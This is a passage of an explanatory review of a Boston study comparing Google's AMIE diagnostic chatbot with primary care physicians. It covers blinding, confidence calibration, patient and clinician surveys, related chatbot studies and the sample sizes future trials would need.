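The evaluators then compared the two sides directly.

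| Which was better | PCP much | PCP slightly | Equal | AMIE slightly | AMIE much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 9 | 9 | 67 | 11 | 2 |
| Management plan | 5 | 21 | 47 | 20 | 5 |

When the evaluators compared whole plans side by side, they preferred the PCP's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25. This does not fit well with Yesil's summary that "human doctors still write better treatment plans". The PCPs' plans were rated easier to carry out and more cost-effective, but the evaluators may have given AMIE credit for something that the separate scales did not measure, such as thoroughness.

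### Why AMIE's plans cost more

Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's plans were less practical and less cost-effective because it knew less about the patients. A PCP who has listened to the woman's chest and heard nothing wrong can change her tablet and wait. Without that exam, AMIE has to allow for pneumonia, so it has more reason to suggest an X-ray. It also has no record showing whether she has already had one.

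This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The practicality scale measured how easily a plan could be carried out "given the context of our health system". The PCPs worked in that system every day and knew which tests they could get quickly. Access to a patient's record would not have given AMIE this knowledge. The researchers conclude that AMIE needs more work on cost and practicality, and that the right answer may vary by location.

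The safety ratings were good for both AMIE and the PCPs, but two of AMIE's plans were rated unfavorably and none of the PCPs' were. Those two were one step above the bottom of the scale, which described a plan likely to cause avoidable harm. With so few cases, the true share of AMIE plans with unfavorable ratings could be between about 1% and 7%. AMIE's plans never reached the patients, so the absence of safety stops is not evidence of how safe the plans were.

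### Whether the evaluators could tell which was which

AMIE usually listed more diagnoses than the PCPs, which would have revealed which list was AMIE's, so the researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite every plan in the same format and in the style of a chatbot. Each plan had to have exactly two steps for tests, two for treatment and two for follow-up, with 10 to 20 words in each step.

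The instructions also told Gemini not to add or remove anything, and it is hard to see how it could always do that and keep to the format. A PCP's plan might be to stop the tablet and see the patient again in a month, which leaves nothing to put under tests. A plan with five tests would have to fit them into two short steps. The format made the plans look alike, but it also hid differences in length and thoroughness that might matter to a patient.

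Members of the study team checked a sample of the rewritten outputs by hand for changes that would matter clinically. They flagged one addition and two changes in 30 of AMIE's outputs, and nothing in 30 of the PCPs'.

The evaluators also tried to guess which output came from AMIE. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so when they did guess, they were right about 70% of the time (59 divided by 84). Brodeur and colleagues present the 59% as evidence that the blinding worked, but its denominator includes cases in which nobody guessed.

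Random guessing would have been right in about 42% of all cases. The published confidence interval for the 59% figure is 49% to 69%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The blinding made the source harder to identify but did not hide it reliably.

The evaluators had several possible clues to which plan was AMIE's. A PCP's plan might have reflected something found during a physical examination. The evaluators also scored the conversations, and the transcripts contained AMIE's suggested diagnoses, so anyone who read a transcript before grading the lists would have had a strong hint. Or they may have assumed that the less practical plan came from the chatbot, in which case the guess followed from the grade and did not bias it.

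The evaluators might have favored their colleagues at the clinic or the system their own paper was about, so it is unclear which side any bias would have helped.

### Unequal information on both sides

Brodeur and colleagues wanted to compare AMIE and the PCPs in their natural settings, so AMIE chatted with patients by text, while the PCPs saw them in person or remotely. The researchers acknowledge that this favored the PCPs, who could draw on the medical record, the examination and AMIE's transcript.

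Cutting the lists probably favored the PCPs too. In 33 of the 88 cases that AMIE got right, the final diagnosis was second or lower on its list. If the PCP had written down only one diagnosis in such a case, the evaluators would not have seen AMIE's correct answer. But the cut also helped AMIE by removing unlikely suggestions that might have made its list look unfocused.

Other features of the comparison put the PCPs at a disadvantage. They wrote their notes for patient care rather than grading, and a busy clinician may leave out possibilities they considered and dismissed. A survey asked the PCPs for a full numbered list of diagnoses, but they returned only 60 of the 98 surveys, and the comparison used the records instead.

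In at least 44 visits, AMIE was compared with a PCP who had read AMIE's interview. If the interview helped the PCP, it raised the score that AMIE had to match. It could also have made the two lists of diagnoses more alike, because a PCP who agreed with AMIE's first suggestion may have written it down. That may be one reason the evaluators rated the lists as equal in 67 cases. The plans are better evidence in this respect, because the PCPs had not seen AMIE's plans.

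The comparison therefore cannot show how the PCPs would have done without AMIE, or how AMIE would have done with a patient's record. Brodeur and colleagues reasonably expect that more information would improve AMIE's performance, but the study did not test this.

### Why the lead from the exams disappeared

The table sets the Boston result beside three of the exams with actors. Each study used a different version of AMIE.

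| Study | How the clinicians worked | Diagnoses | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Text chat | AMIE ahead | AMIE ahead |
| Liévin and colleagues | Text chat, with guidelines | Not the main question | AMIE ahead on most measures |
| Boston study | Ordinary visits, with records and AMIE's transcript | No significant difference | PCPs ahead on cost and practicality |
| Nagda and colleagues | Video calls | AMIE ahead for the top diagnosis | AMIE ahead |

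Typing may explain part of the difference, since it had held the physicians back in the early exams, while the Boston PCPs could talk to their patients. It cannot explain all of it, because the physicians in the 2026 video exam could also talk, and AMIE still ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than they did. However, that version of AMIE could also see and hear the patient, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of typing on physicians' performance.

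Shortening AMIE's lists doesn't explain the difference either, because Tu and colleagues also shortened them to match the physicians', and AMIE stayed ahead. The size of the Boston study is also a poor explanation. A small study can fail to confirm a real lead, but the Boston ratings leaned toward the PCPs.

The PCPs' extra information is a more convincing reason. In the exams, nobody had a real medical record or could physically examine a patient, and no physician had read AMIE's interview first. A clinician who knows that a patient had the same rash last year has less need for a chatbot's skill at weighing symptoms.

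The source of the correct answers also changed. In the exams, case writers set the diagnosis in advance, independently of the physicians being tested. In Boston, the PCPs helped create the record that the panel used. An evaluator who knew the final diagnosis would tend to find it on the PCP's list.

The graders and their questions also differed. Specialists judged the first exams, and a *Nature* referee was concerned that they might favor long lists and extra tests. The Boston evaluators were generalists who rated cost and practicality in their own health system separately, and those were the two scales on which AMIE did significantly worse than the clinicians. AMIE may have succeeded earlier partly because nobody had to pay for the tests or schedule them.

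The study cannot show how much each of these differences mattered, because they were all present at once. Researchers could separate the effects of some of them by giving AMIE the patient's record, or by withholding AMIE's transcript from a randomly chosen half of the PCPs.

AMIE's accuracy figures from different studies are not directly comparable. It put the correct diagnosis first in 29% of the difficult journal cases, 56% of the Boston cases and 91% of the video exam cases. The difference between the last two figures does not measure a decline in AMIE's ability, because the studies used different versions of AMIE and different kinds of cases. Actors in the exam followed scripts with clues that led to a known diagnosis, whereas a real patient may have a vague complaint that nobody ever fully explains.

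### AMIE was no less confident when it was wrong

AMIE's running notes gave a probability for each diagnosis it was considering, and the researchers tracked these probabilities through each chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted them and, given the final diagnosis, rated the quality of AMIE's list of diagnoses after each turn. The researchers then compared the 55 chats in which AMIE's top diagnosis was correct with the others.

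The researchers measured AMIE's confidence by the probability it assigned to its leading diagnosis and by the entropy of its whole list of diagnoses. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are spread more evenly, so lower entropy means less uncertainty. For example, five equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2.3 bits. If one has a probability of 80% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 1.1 bits.

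AMIE's confidence rose and its uncertainty fell as the chats went on, whether or not it reached the right diagnosis, and neither measure differed significantly between the successful and unsuccessful chats. After the first turn, its list of diagnoses was already much more accurate in the successful chats than in the unsuccessful ones. Further questions improved the list only in the successful chats, while its accuracy stayed about the same in the others.

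In the cough case, AMIE might start by giving a lingering viral infection a 40% probability and end at 80%. Those numbers could be the same whether the infection or the tablet caused the cough, so a clinic could not safely use them to decide which patients' lists a physician should review more closely.

Brodeur and colleagues compare this with premature closure, a common error in which a physician settles on an explanation too early and stops looking for others. They also cite studies in which physicians' confidence had little to do with whether they were right. Some of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Some complaints are easy to recognize from the first message, so those chats would tend to start and end well. The unsuccessful group would contain more of the cases that even a longer chat could not resolve.

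The researchers conclude that showing physicians AMIE's reasoning would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses. Their data don't establish this, because no PCP in the study saw the reasoning. It contained more than probabilities, and a physician might spot a mistaken assumption in it even if AMIE's stated confidence was useless.

The analysis was exploratory and its sample was small, so it could have missed a modest link between confidence and accuracy. A Gemini model also graded the lists, which came from a system built on Gemini. The analysis combined chats from Pro and Flash, though one model's confidence might match its accuracy more closely than the other's.

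## What patients and clinicians reported, and how it differed from simulation

Most patients in the Boston study liked talking to AMIE, and their attitudes to AI improved afterward. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. Patient actors had rated earlier versions of AMIE higher, especially on trust. PCPs who read AMIE's interview before a visit mostly found it helpful, but the study has no PCP opinion on its helpfulness for more than half of the visits.

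Brodeur and colleagues collected these views through surveys and interviews. Of the 98 patients, 90 filled in the survey before the chat, 89 the one after it, and 88 the one after the appointment.

### Attitudes to AI before and after the chat

In all three surveys, patients rated the same nine statements from the General Attitudes towards AI Scale (GAAIS), with answers ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six expressed favorable views, such as being impressed by what AI can do or being willing to interact with it as a patient. The other three were that AI is dangerous, that it makes many errors, and that hospitals use it unethically. The researchers averaged each patient's ratings into one score, and also calculated separate scores for AI's perceived usefulness and for concerns about it.

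Attitudes improved after the chat (p < 0.001) and stayed at about the same level after the appointment (p = 0.86). Ratings of usefulness and concerns both followed this pattern. Brodeur and colleagues show the scores in a chart and give the p-values in the text.

The p-values alone show that attitudes improved, but not by how much. A patient who moves one step on one of the nine statements changes her average by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. If most patients moved that far in the same direction, the p-value would be very low even though hardly anyone had really changed their mind. The last survey also came within days of the chat, so it provides little evidence of whether the improvement lasted.

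AMIE may not be the only reason for patients' favorable responses. They filled in the second survey after the supervising physician's debrief, which could itself have improved their mood. They had also volunteered for the study and were paid $25, later raised to $50, for the chat. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have given higher ratings because they knew they were being observed.

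The researchers describe the higher GAAIS scores as an increase in trust, but none of the nine statements mentions trust, and all of them are about AI in general. Patients were less positive when asked directly whether this chatbot was trustworthy.

### How patients rated the conversation

Patients rated the conversation on parts of the scales that Google had used with actors. They gave AMIE high marks for being polite, putting them at ease, listening, and explaining their condition. Most said they would be happy to use it again. Fewer than 10% gave an unfavorable rating on any question from the British patient questionnaire.

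The two weak results were for the statements that the chatbot would keep information confidential and that it was honest and trustworthy. Fewer than half of the patients agreed with each statement, but few disagreed, so most of the others were undecided.

Being undecided about confidentiality was reasonable, because patients can't tell where their data goes from a conversation the way they can tell whether the chatbot was polite. In this study, a physician read every message, research staff emailed the transcript to the PCP, and Google later received a copy with identifying details removed. A patient who knew this might well hesitate to call the chat confidential, however well AMIE had behaved. A hospital could probably address this better by explaining who sees the data than by changing the chatbot.

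Patients also gave AMIE lower ratings for involving them in treatment decisions and for providing a suitable treatment plan. AMIE had instructions to leave both to the PCP, so these ratings don't really indicate failures. More than a fifth of patients said that these points did not apply or that they could not rate them.

The clinical evaluators read the transcripts later and answered four of the questions that the patients answered. The table shows the evaluators' ratings of the 98 chats.

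| | Highest rating | Second highest | Middle rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing the patient's concerns | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirming the patient's understanding | 96 | 2 | 0 |
| Empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 |
| Looking after the patient's welfare | 96 | 1 | 1 |

Patients gave lower ratings than the evaluators on all four. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers combined the scores. Each evaluator rating in the table is the median of three, so if two evaluators gave a chat 5 out of 5 and the third gave it 3, the result is 5. Patients' ratings were not combined this way, so every low rating counted. The evaluators' scores were also so close to the maximum that patients could hardly have rated the chats higher.

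The two groups were also judging different things. Evaluators are the better judges of whether AMIE took a thorough history. They can also see that it wrote a sympathetic sentence, but only patients know whether that sentence helped and whether they felt understood. Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that doctors' and patients' opinions of the same consultation are often only weakly related.

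### Why actors may have rated AMIE higher

Brodeur and colleagues report that the Boston patients tended to give lower ratings than the actors in earlier AMIE studies, though the paper doesn't give the size of the gap. The general pattern was similar, with good ratings for most aspects of the conversation, but the real patients' ratings of trust were consistently worse.

Although patients' ratings were lower, the Boston clinicians rated AMIE's conversations higher than the specialists had in the study by Tu and colleagues, which used an older model. A decline in AMIE's conversational skills is therefore unlikely to explain the patients' lower ratings.

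The comparison between patients and actors is loose because the two groups lived in different countries and used different versions of AMIE. Each actor also took the same case to a physician who was typing under a time limit, which may have made AMIE look good. The Boston patients were more likely to compare AMIE with their usual doctor.

A more basic problem with asking actors about trust, however, is that they reveal nothing about themselves to the chatbot. Seven of the 98 Boston patients had a final diagnosis in a category that covers vaginal discharge and sexually transmitted infections. A patient with such a complaint may worry about who will read what she types. When researchers ask an actor playing her whether the chatbot will keep information confidential, the actor can only guess how a real patient would feel.

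The same applies to honesty. A sick person has to decide whether to believe AMIE and may suffer if it is wrong, while an actor is following a script and is not harmed by a wrong answer. The actors in the exam by Tu and colleagues also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The Boston patients knew they were using a chatbot, and some may have distrusted it for that reason alone.

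Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect fundamental limitations of simulated exams. This explanation is convincing for the trust ratings. Actors' ratings still seem useful for checking whether a chatbot is polite and clear, since real patients also rated AMIE well on those points.

### What patients said in interviews

The researchers interviewed 20 of the patients and grouped what they said into themes. This method is good for identifying the kinds of opinion people hold, but not for measuring how common each one is. Those interviewed were 80% female and 15% Black, compared with 68% and 26% of all patients in the study.

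Patients tried AMIE partly out of curiosity and partly to prepare for a short appointment. They liked being able to organize their thoughts and give their doctor more background. AMIE's plain language and detailed questions about each patient's problem compared well with the forms patients usually fill in before a visit, which tend to be checklists.

Many patients were skeptical at first but became more positive as the chat went on. They often described AMIE as empathetic and human-like, and some found it less intimidating than a clinic, where they could feel under pressure.

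Patients' concerns matched the survey results. They worried about privacy and wanted to know how their data would reach their PCP, especially if a clinic used such a system outside a study, without the same consent process. They also doubted that AMIE could handle complex or high-risk problems, and thought it suited primary care questions rather than emergencies.

Patients also said that AMIE had helped communication at their appointments and increased their trust. Only those interviewed after their appointments could know this.

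### What the PCPs' surveys show

PCPs had read AMIE's material in 44 of the 60 visits for which they returned surveys. The table shows their opinions of it.

| PCP's opinion | Visits | Share of the 44 | Share of all 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE's material was helpful for preparing | 33 | 75% | 34% |
| They trusted the information from the chat | 28 | 64% | 29% |
| The chat definitely or probably changed what they did | 25 | 57% | 26% |

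Live Well News reports that the chatbot helped doctors prepare for 33 of 44 visits. Hits Radio gives the less clear figure of 75% of cases, which is correct for the 44 surveys but not for the study as a whole.

PCPs did not return a survey for 38 of the 98 visits, so their views on those visits are unknown. If AMIE's material helped in all 38, it helped in 71 visits overall, or 72%. If it helped in none of them, the total is 33 visits, or 34%. A figure near the top of that range seems unlikely, because a PCP who had not opened the transcript had less reason to return a survey about it.

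In 44 responses, PCPs called the material very helpful in 18 visits, somewhat helpful in 15, neither helpful nor unhelpful in seven, and somewhat unhelpful in four. Only one disagreed with the statement about trusting the information, while 14 were neutral. One PCP rated a chat somewhat harmful.

However, these 44 opinions came from fewer than 44 clinicians. At most 11 attending physicians were due to see 62 of the patients, an average of nearly six each, so a few enthusiasts could have strongly affected the results.

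The survey form may also have encouraged favorable comments. PCPs had to explain why the material was helpful or unhelpful, and the three example reasons on the form were all positive. One was that AMIE had uncovered information the PCP would not otherwise have had. This probably affected the written explanations more than the ratings, because PCPs gave the ratings first.

### From gathering facts to checking them

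The researchers also interviewed the ten PCPs who had seen the most patients in the study. They said AMIE had shifted their work during the visit from gathering information to checking it. With the woman who has a cough, the PCP could start by confirming that she began taking a new blood pressure tablet before the cough started, instead of asking what medicines she takes. That would leave more of the appointment for deciding what to do.

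The PCPs said AMIE's transcripts and summaries often had more detail than standard intake notes, and compared them to the work of a third-year medical student. The supervising physicians were more generous and described AMIE as a "resident-level tool".

The PCPs said that patients who had used AMIE arrived with a clearer story and better questions. Patients who had searched for their symptoms online often brought scattered, irrelevant information, whereas AMIE's users seemed to understand their own problem better and to be less anxious. The PCPs said this helped them build rapport faster and involve patients more in decisions. Their comments support the claim in the headline of Schaekermann's announcement for Google that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians, but they are the impressions of ten clinicians.

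A PCP who mainly checks the history AMIE took may miss what AMIE left out. Supervising physicians warned about relying too much on the chatbot, but the study did not measure whether PCPs asked fewer questions of their own.

Some PCPs complained that the material came at the wrong time. They normally prepare for all their appointments in one session, but a patient could chat with AMIE several days earlier. A PCP who read the transcript when it arrived then had to review the patient again before the visit. Brodeur and colleagues think a better workflow could solve this, for example by sending transcripts automatically through the clinic's electronic records.

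The transcript also did not always go to the doctor with final authority over the care plan. When a resident saw the patient, an attending physician had to oversee the plan, but the clinic could not predict which attending it would be, so staff sent the material only to the resident. The attending might hear about AMIE's findings secondhand or not at all.

### Time saved and patients' health

The paper does not report how long visits took, so the PCPs' positive comments do not show that AMIE saved time. A fair measurement would add up the time PCPs spent reading the transcript, seeing the patient and writing notes, and compare the total with similar visits without AMIE. If reading took five minutes and shortened the visit by three, the PCP would lose two minutes even if the material was very helpful.

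The live supervision and debriefs almost certainly used more physician time than the chats saved. A clinic might save time with lighter supervision, but the study did not test that.

The survey after the appointment asked patients whether their visit was more efficient than it would have been without AI, and whether they had avoided repeating information unnecessarily. The preprint does not report the answers. Even favorable answers would be limited evidence, because patients had to imagine how the same visit would have gone without AMIE.

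Brodeur and colleagues cite somewhat better evidence from a randomized trial in which patients used a different chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the consultations became more efficient. This makes time savings in primary care plausible, although a specialist visit is a different kind of appointment.

The surveys also cannot show whether patients got better care. A PCP who said the chat had changed what they did might have asked a useful extra question, ordered an unnecessary test or chosen a better treatment. The later review of medical records did not measure whether patients recovered faster than they would have without AMIE.

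### When people used chatbots without a clinician

Two studies of other systems help show how far results from simulations carry over to ordinary users. The University of Oxford led a randomized study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 and described in the university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. In July, *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) reported Google's study of a symptom-checking chatbot.

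| | Boston study | Oxford study | SymptomAI study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 98 clinic patients | Nearly 1,300 members of the public | 13,917 volunteers |
| Symptoms | Their own | From cases written by doctors | Their own |
| What the researchers assigned by chance | Nothing | A chatbot or the person's usual sources | One of five chatbot versions |
| Whose diagnosis they scored | AMIE's | The participant's | The chatbot's |

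In the Oxford study, participants read a description of a medical problem and imagined it was their own. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is exhausted and constantly out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to a hospital.

Researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot (ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Writing about the study in *AI in primary care*, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) report that chatbot users were less likely than the comparison group to identify a relevant condition and no better at choosing the right kind of care. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

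The models did much better without human users, identifying relevant conditions in the vast majority of cases when the researchers gave them the case descriptions directly. They also did well when another language model played the user. Either kind of test would have made a developer far too confident about how well the public would do with these chatbots.

In the conversations, participants often did not know which details to mention, and the models sometimes misunderstood the details they were given. Small differences in how people worded a question could produce very different answers. In many chats the model suggested a relevant diagnosis, but the participant left it out of their final answer. The University of Oxford notes that the replies mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart.

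The Oxford study is a strong reason to be cautious about tests in which a language model plays the patient. Google's researchers used such tests to see how AMIE handled patients with difficult personalities, to check whether its running notes helped, and to compare newer models. Exams with patient actors are more realistic, but actors know their cases well and are used to being interviewed, so they are less likely than the Oxford participants to leave out an important detail.

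Patients in the Boston study had protections that the Oxford participants lacked. AMIE led the interview, so patients did not have to know which facts mattered. The debrief and the PCP's copy of AMIE's list also limited the harm if a patient misunderstood or forgot a suggestion. The Oxford result is therefore more relevant to what might happen if people used a similar chatbot at home and decided for themselves whether to see a doctor. It does not predict how AMIE would do in a supervised clinic.

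The study is also limited because its participants were not ill, and people may take more care over their own symptoms than over a stranger's. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details.

### What SymptomAI adds

SymptomAI tested one of these possible improvements, having the chatbot ask the questions. The 13,917 participants each used a phone app to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of the chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two versions could ask any follow-up questions, and two drew on standard questions taught in medical school. The fifth was the model without special instructions, which let the user lead the conversation.

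Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants who had seen a healthcare provider what diagnosis they had received. Clinicians in panels of three read the chat transcripts, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses. Each clinician then ranked SymptomAI's list against the other two clinicians' lists without knowing who had written which.

The clinicians ranked SymptomAI's list first 53.3% of the time, compared with about a third if all three lists had been equally good. The diagnosis that the participant later reported also appeared more often in SymptomAI's top five suggestions than in the clinicians' lists. SymptomAI's advantage was largest when the clinicians were least confident in their answers.

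All four versions that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the plain model. This fits the Oxford finding that people often don't know what to tell a chatbot, and suggests that a good interview can partly solve that problem. It also supports the Boston team's decision to have AMIE lead the interview.

The comparison with clinicians is less convincing. The clinicians could only read what SymptomAI had asked, and Breda and Sunshine acknowledge that clinicians might have gathered different information if they had led the interview. They also could not examine the patient or look at medical records. In this respect the study is more like the exams with actors than the Boston study, in which PCPs had all of these advantages and AMIE did not outperform them.

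The accuracy results cover fewer than the study's 13,917 participants, because only people who saw a provider and reported a diagnosis could be counted. This excludes people whose symptoms cleared up without a visit. Participants reported their own diagnoses, a weaker standard than the Boston panel's review of medical records. Some participants with chronic illnesses may also have known what they had before they started, which would have made their descriptions easier to diagnose.

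Like the Boston study, this one cannot show whether people are better off with the chatbot than without it, because every participant used some version of SymptomAI.

The SymptomAI and Boston researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, while the Oxford researchers scored what people concluded after using a chatbot. The difference matters because the Oxford participants often overlooked a relevant diagnosis in the chat. In their surveys, the Boston researchers did not ask patients what they thought was wrong with them after talking to AMIE, or what they would have done if they had not already had an appointment.

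## Which trials and deployment steps come next

Google has named one trial that could show whether patients are better off with its conversational AI than without it, a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, an American telehealth company. Google described the trial as ongoing in August 2026 but has not disclosed how many patients will take part, what the main outcome is or exactly which system the trial tests.

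The Boston researchers and Google have also suggested steps that no announced study covers, such as video consultations with real patients. Outside doctors want more than the researchers or Google have promised.

### The trial with Included Health

Schaekermann and Chen announced the trial on February 3, 2026, about five weeks before the Boston preprint came out. They wrote that the Boston study had shown "strong indications of safety", which nobody outside the team could check at the time. The trial still needed approval from an institutional review board, which it had by March 17, according to Hassidim and Chou (2026) in *Google Research at The Check Up*. Schaekermann (2026) wrote in June that Google had launched the trial, in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, and Palepu and Schaekermann called it ongoing in August. That appears to be the latest public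 update as of early December, and Google has not announced any results.

The descriptions "launched" and "ongoing" leave unclear how many patients have enrolled, if any. A registry entry would normally list the start date, planned number of participants and main outcome, but there does not appear to be a public one for this trial. The Boston study's entry became public two days after that study began. Without an entry for this trial, readers will struggle to tell later whether the researchers changed their main outcome after seeing the data.

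Schaekermann and Chen wrote that the trial will recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare the AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care. They said the AI would be "managing patient interactions", which could mean interviewing patients before a visit, as in Boston, or taking over part of the visit itself. They did not say whether a physician would watch these interactions.

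They wrote that the system builds on AMIE and two other Google projects, not that it is AMIE itself. The other projects are the Personal Health Agent, which analyzes sleep and activity data from wearable devices, and Wayfinding AI, which helps people search for health information. A good result might therefore provide little evidence about the chatbot that the Boston patients used.

Included Health's patients will probably differ from the Boston clinic's too. The company works with health plans and employers, including more than a third of the ten largest American companies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Included Health rolls out AI assistant for members*. Many of its patients are therefore likely to be insured and of working age. The trial could cover far more places and complaints than one clinic, but it may do little to fill the gap in evidence on older people.

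The clinicians will also lose part of the advantage that the Boston PCPs had, because on a video call they can't, for example, listen to the chest of a patient with a cough. If the AI does better in this trial than AMIE did in Boston, the virtual setting could be one of the reasons.

### What researchers suggest and outside doctors demand

The Boston researchers' *Lancet* paper called for studies of diagnostic safety, communication between patients and clinicians, doctors' workload, cost and the level of oversight needed, Hits Radio reports. Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs objected that the study could not show how safe AMIE would be without close supervision. Before Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses such tools, she wants, among other things, larger, independent comparisons with current care, appropriate regulation and clear clinical accountability.

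The table compares these and other proposals with what Google has announced.

| What to study | Who asks for it | In Google's announcements of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with current care | Boston researchers, Google, Tzortziou Brown | Yes |
| Safety | Boston researchers, Tzortziou Brown | Yes, but no measure given |
| Patients' health outcomes | Tzortziou Brown | No outcomes named |
| Doctors' workload | Boston researchers, Tzortziou Brown | No measure given |
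| Cost | Boston researchers | Not mentioned |
| Level of oversight | Boston researchers | Not mentioned |
| Inequalities between patients | Tzortziou Brown | Not mentioned |
| Voice or video with real patients | Google | Not mentioned |
| Access to health records | Boston researchers | Not mentioned |
| Patients not already screened for emergencies | Boston researchers | Not mentioned |
| Research independent of Google | Tzortziou Brown | No, Google is a partner in the trial |

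The trial may well measure outcomes that Google has not mentioned, such as workload and cost, which would be natural choices for a company that employs clinicians.

Independent testing will be harder to arrange because an outside team would need Google's cooperation to test AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues write that they will work with research partners, regulators and healthcare providers on further validation. That work could satisfy Tzortziou Brown if an outside team chose the outcomes, held the data and could publish a bad result, but the preprint includes no such details.

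Google's researchers partly agree with her about inequalities. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam call for more research on how people's health literacy, confidence with technology and experience of chatbots affect their interactions with the AI. A trial would have to recruit enough people who struggle in these areas that it could report their results separately. Otherwise, an average improvement could hide worse care for patients with poor English.

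The suggested additions of voice, video and records would give AMIE more of the information a doctor has. Google has tested the video version only with actors, and Palepu and Schaekermann say it needs testing with real patients, including those with conditions that actors cannot portray. Brodeur and colleagues suggest linking AMIE to the software that some doctors already use to listen to visits and draft notes. If a doctor said aloud that a patient's lungs sounded clear, AMIE could move pneumonia lower on its list of possible causes.

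More information should improve AMIE's plans, but it also makes protecting patients' privacy more important. Fewer than half of the Boston patients believed the chatbot would keep what they typed confidential, and it had no access to their medical records.

Brodeur and colleagues also say that AI could one day make some assessments and decisions on its own. They say this would require, among other things, more safety studies and research on which situations are suitable. The safety studies would have to enroll unscreened patients, because staff at the Boston clinic had already screened out emergencies. Tzortziou Brown says AI should support GPs' decisions and their relationships with patients, not replace them, and points out that GPs get to know a patient over years.

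### What a controlled trial has to decide

The result of a trial can depend on what researchers compare the chatbot with. In the SymptomAI study that Breda and Sunshine reported, every group used a chatbot, but the obvious comparison for AMIE is the clinic's usual care. If patients in the chatbot group also spoke to a supervising physician, as in Boston, they would get extra time with a doctor as well as a chatbot. The comparison group would need a similar conversation, or the researchers would not know whether the chatbot or the extra time with a doctor had helped.

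A randomized trial from China shows another version of this problem. It tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. This is probably the trial that Brodeur and colleagues cite on saving time. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, the researchers randomized 2,138 people at two centers. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA without staff help and 4.41 minutes without PreA. Patients who had used PreA rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who had not.

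The PreA trial gives better evidence on time than anything from Boston. But for patients who had not used PreA, the specialists received a report with only the patient's age and sex, so the trial does not show whether a chatbot works better than an ordinary questionnaire. The visits were also very short, and saving a minute and a quarter matters much more in a four-minute consultation than in a 20-minute one. The patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot.

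The next decision is whether to randomize patients or clinicians. Randomizing patients is simpler and needs fewer of them, but each clinician then sees patients from both groups and may use habits learned with one group on the other. For example, a PCP who has learned from AMIE's transcripts to ask about new medicines might start asking every patient. That would help the comparison group and make AMIE look less useful than it is.

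Randomizing whole clinics or clinicians, known as cluster randomization, avoids most of this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used it to test an AI tool for clinicians. It requires a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less new information. If each clinician has 20 patients in the trial and the correlation between those patients' outcomes is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + (19 × 0.05) = 1.95 times as many patients.

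The researchers also have to choose a main outcome in advance. Consultation time is easy to measure, but a shorter visit can be a worse one. It would be better to measure whether patients get the right treatment sooner or avoid an unplanned trip to an emergency room. Google's Fitbit business has registered *Generative AI pre-visit care tool for Fitbit users*, a study with 40,000 planned participants that is separate from the Included Health trial. Its outcomes are mostly about usability and what the AI writes, so even a study this large won't show whether the tool makes anyone healthier.

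### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's urgent care patients have some bad outcome within a month, and the researchers want to know if a chatbot can lower this to 7%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. They also want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

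n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.10 × 0.90) + (0.07 × 0.93)] ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false findings and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results would vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect, so detecting a small difference takes a very large trial.

| Fall the trial should detect | Patients needed in each group |
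|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 10% to 7% | 1,350 |
| 10% to 9% | 13,500 |
| 1% to 0.7% | 14,700 |

Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% would require about 2,700 patients, or 1,350 in each group. Reaching that number at the Boston study's pace would take 18 years, so it makes sense to work with a nationwide provider. Randomizing clinicians, as in the example above, would raise the requirement to about 2,600 patients in each group.

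Dropouts further increase the number of patients a trial needs. In Boston, only 70% of those who agreed by phone completed both a chat and a visit. A trial has to count everyone it assigned to the chatbot, including those who never finished, because people who drop out may be older, sicker or worse with computers. If 30% of the chatbot group dropped out and got no benefit, a fall from 10% to 7% among the others would become a fall from 10% to 7.9% overall. Detecting that smaller fall would take about 2,900 patients in each group.

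A clinic might accept a chatbot that saved time and did no harm. Testing for harm would require a non-inferiority trial with a margin set in advance, which the earlier AMIE studies lacked. If a bad outcome affected 10% of patients in both groups, showing that the chatbot raised that rate by no more than three percentage points would take about 1,570 patients in each group.

None of these trials would be large enough to settle whether the chatbot causes rare, serious harm. The last row of the table gives an idea of the numbers involved, and many serious harms are much rarer than 1%. Clinics would have to keep looking for these harms after the trials, which depends partly on how much checking physicians do.

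### From watching every chat to checking a sample

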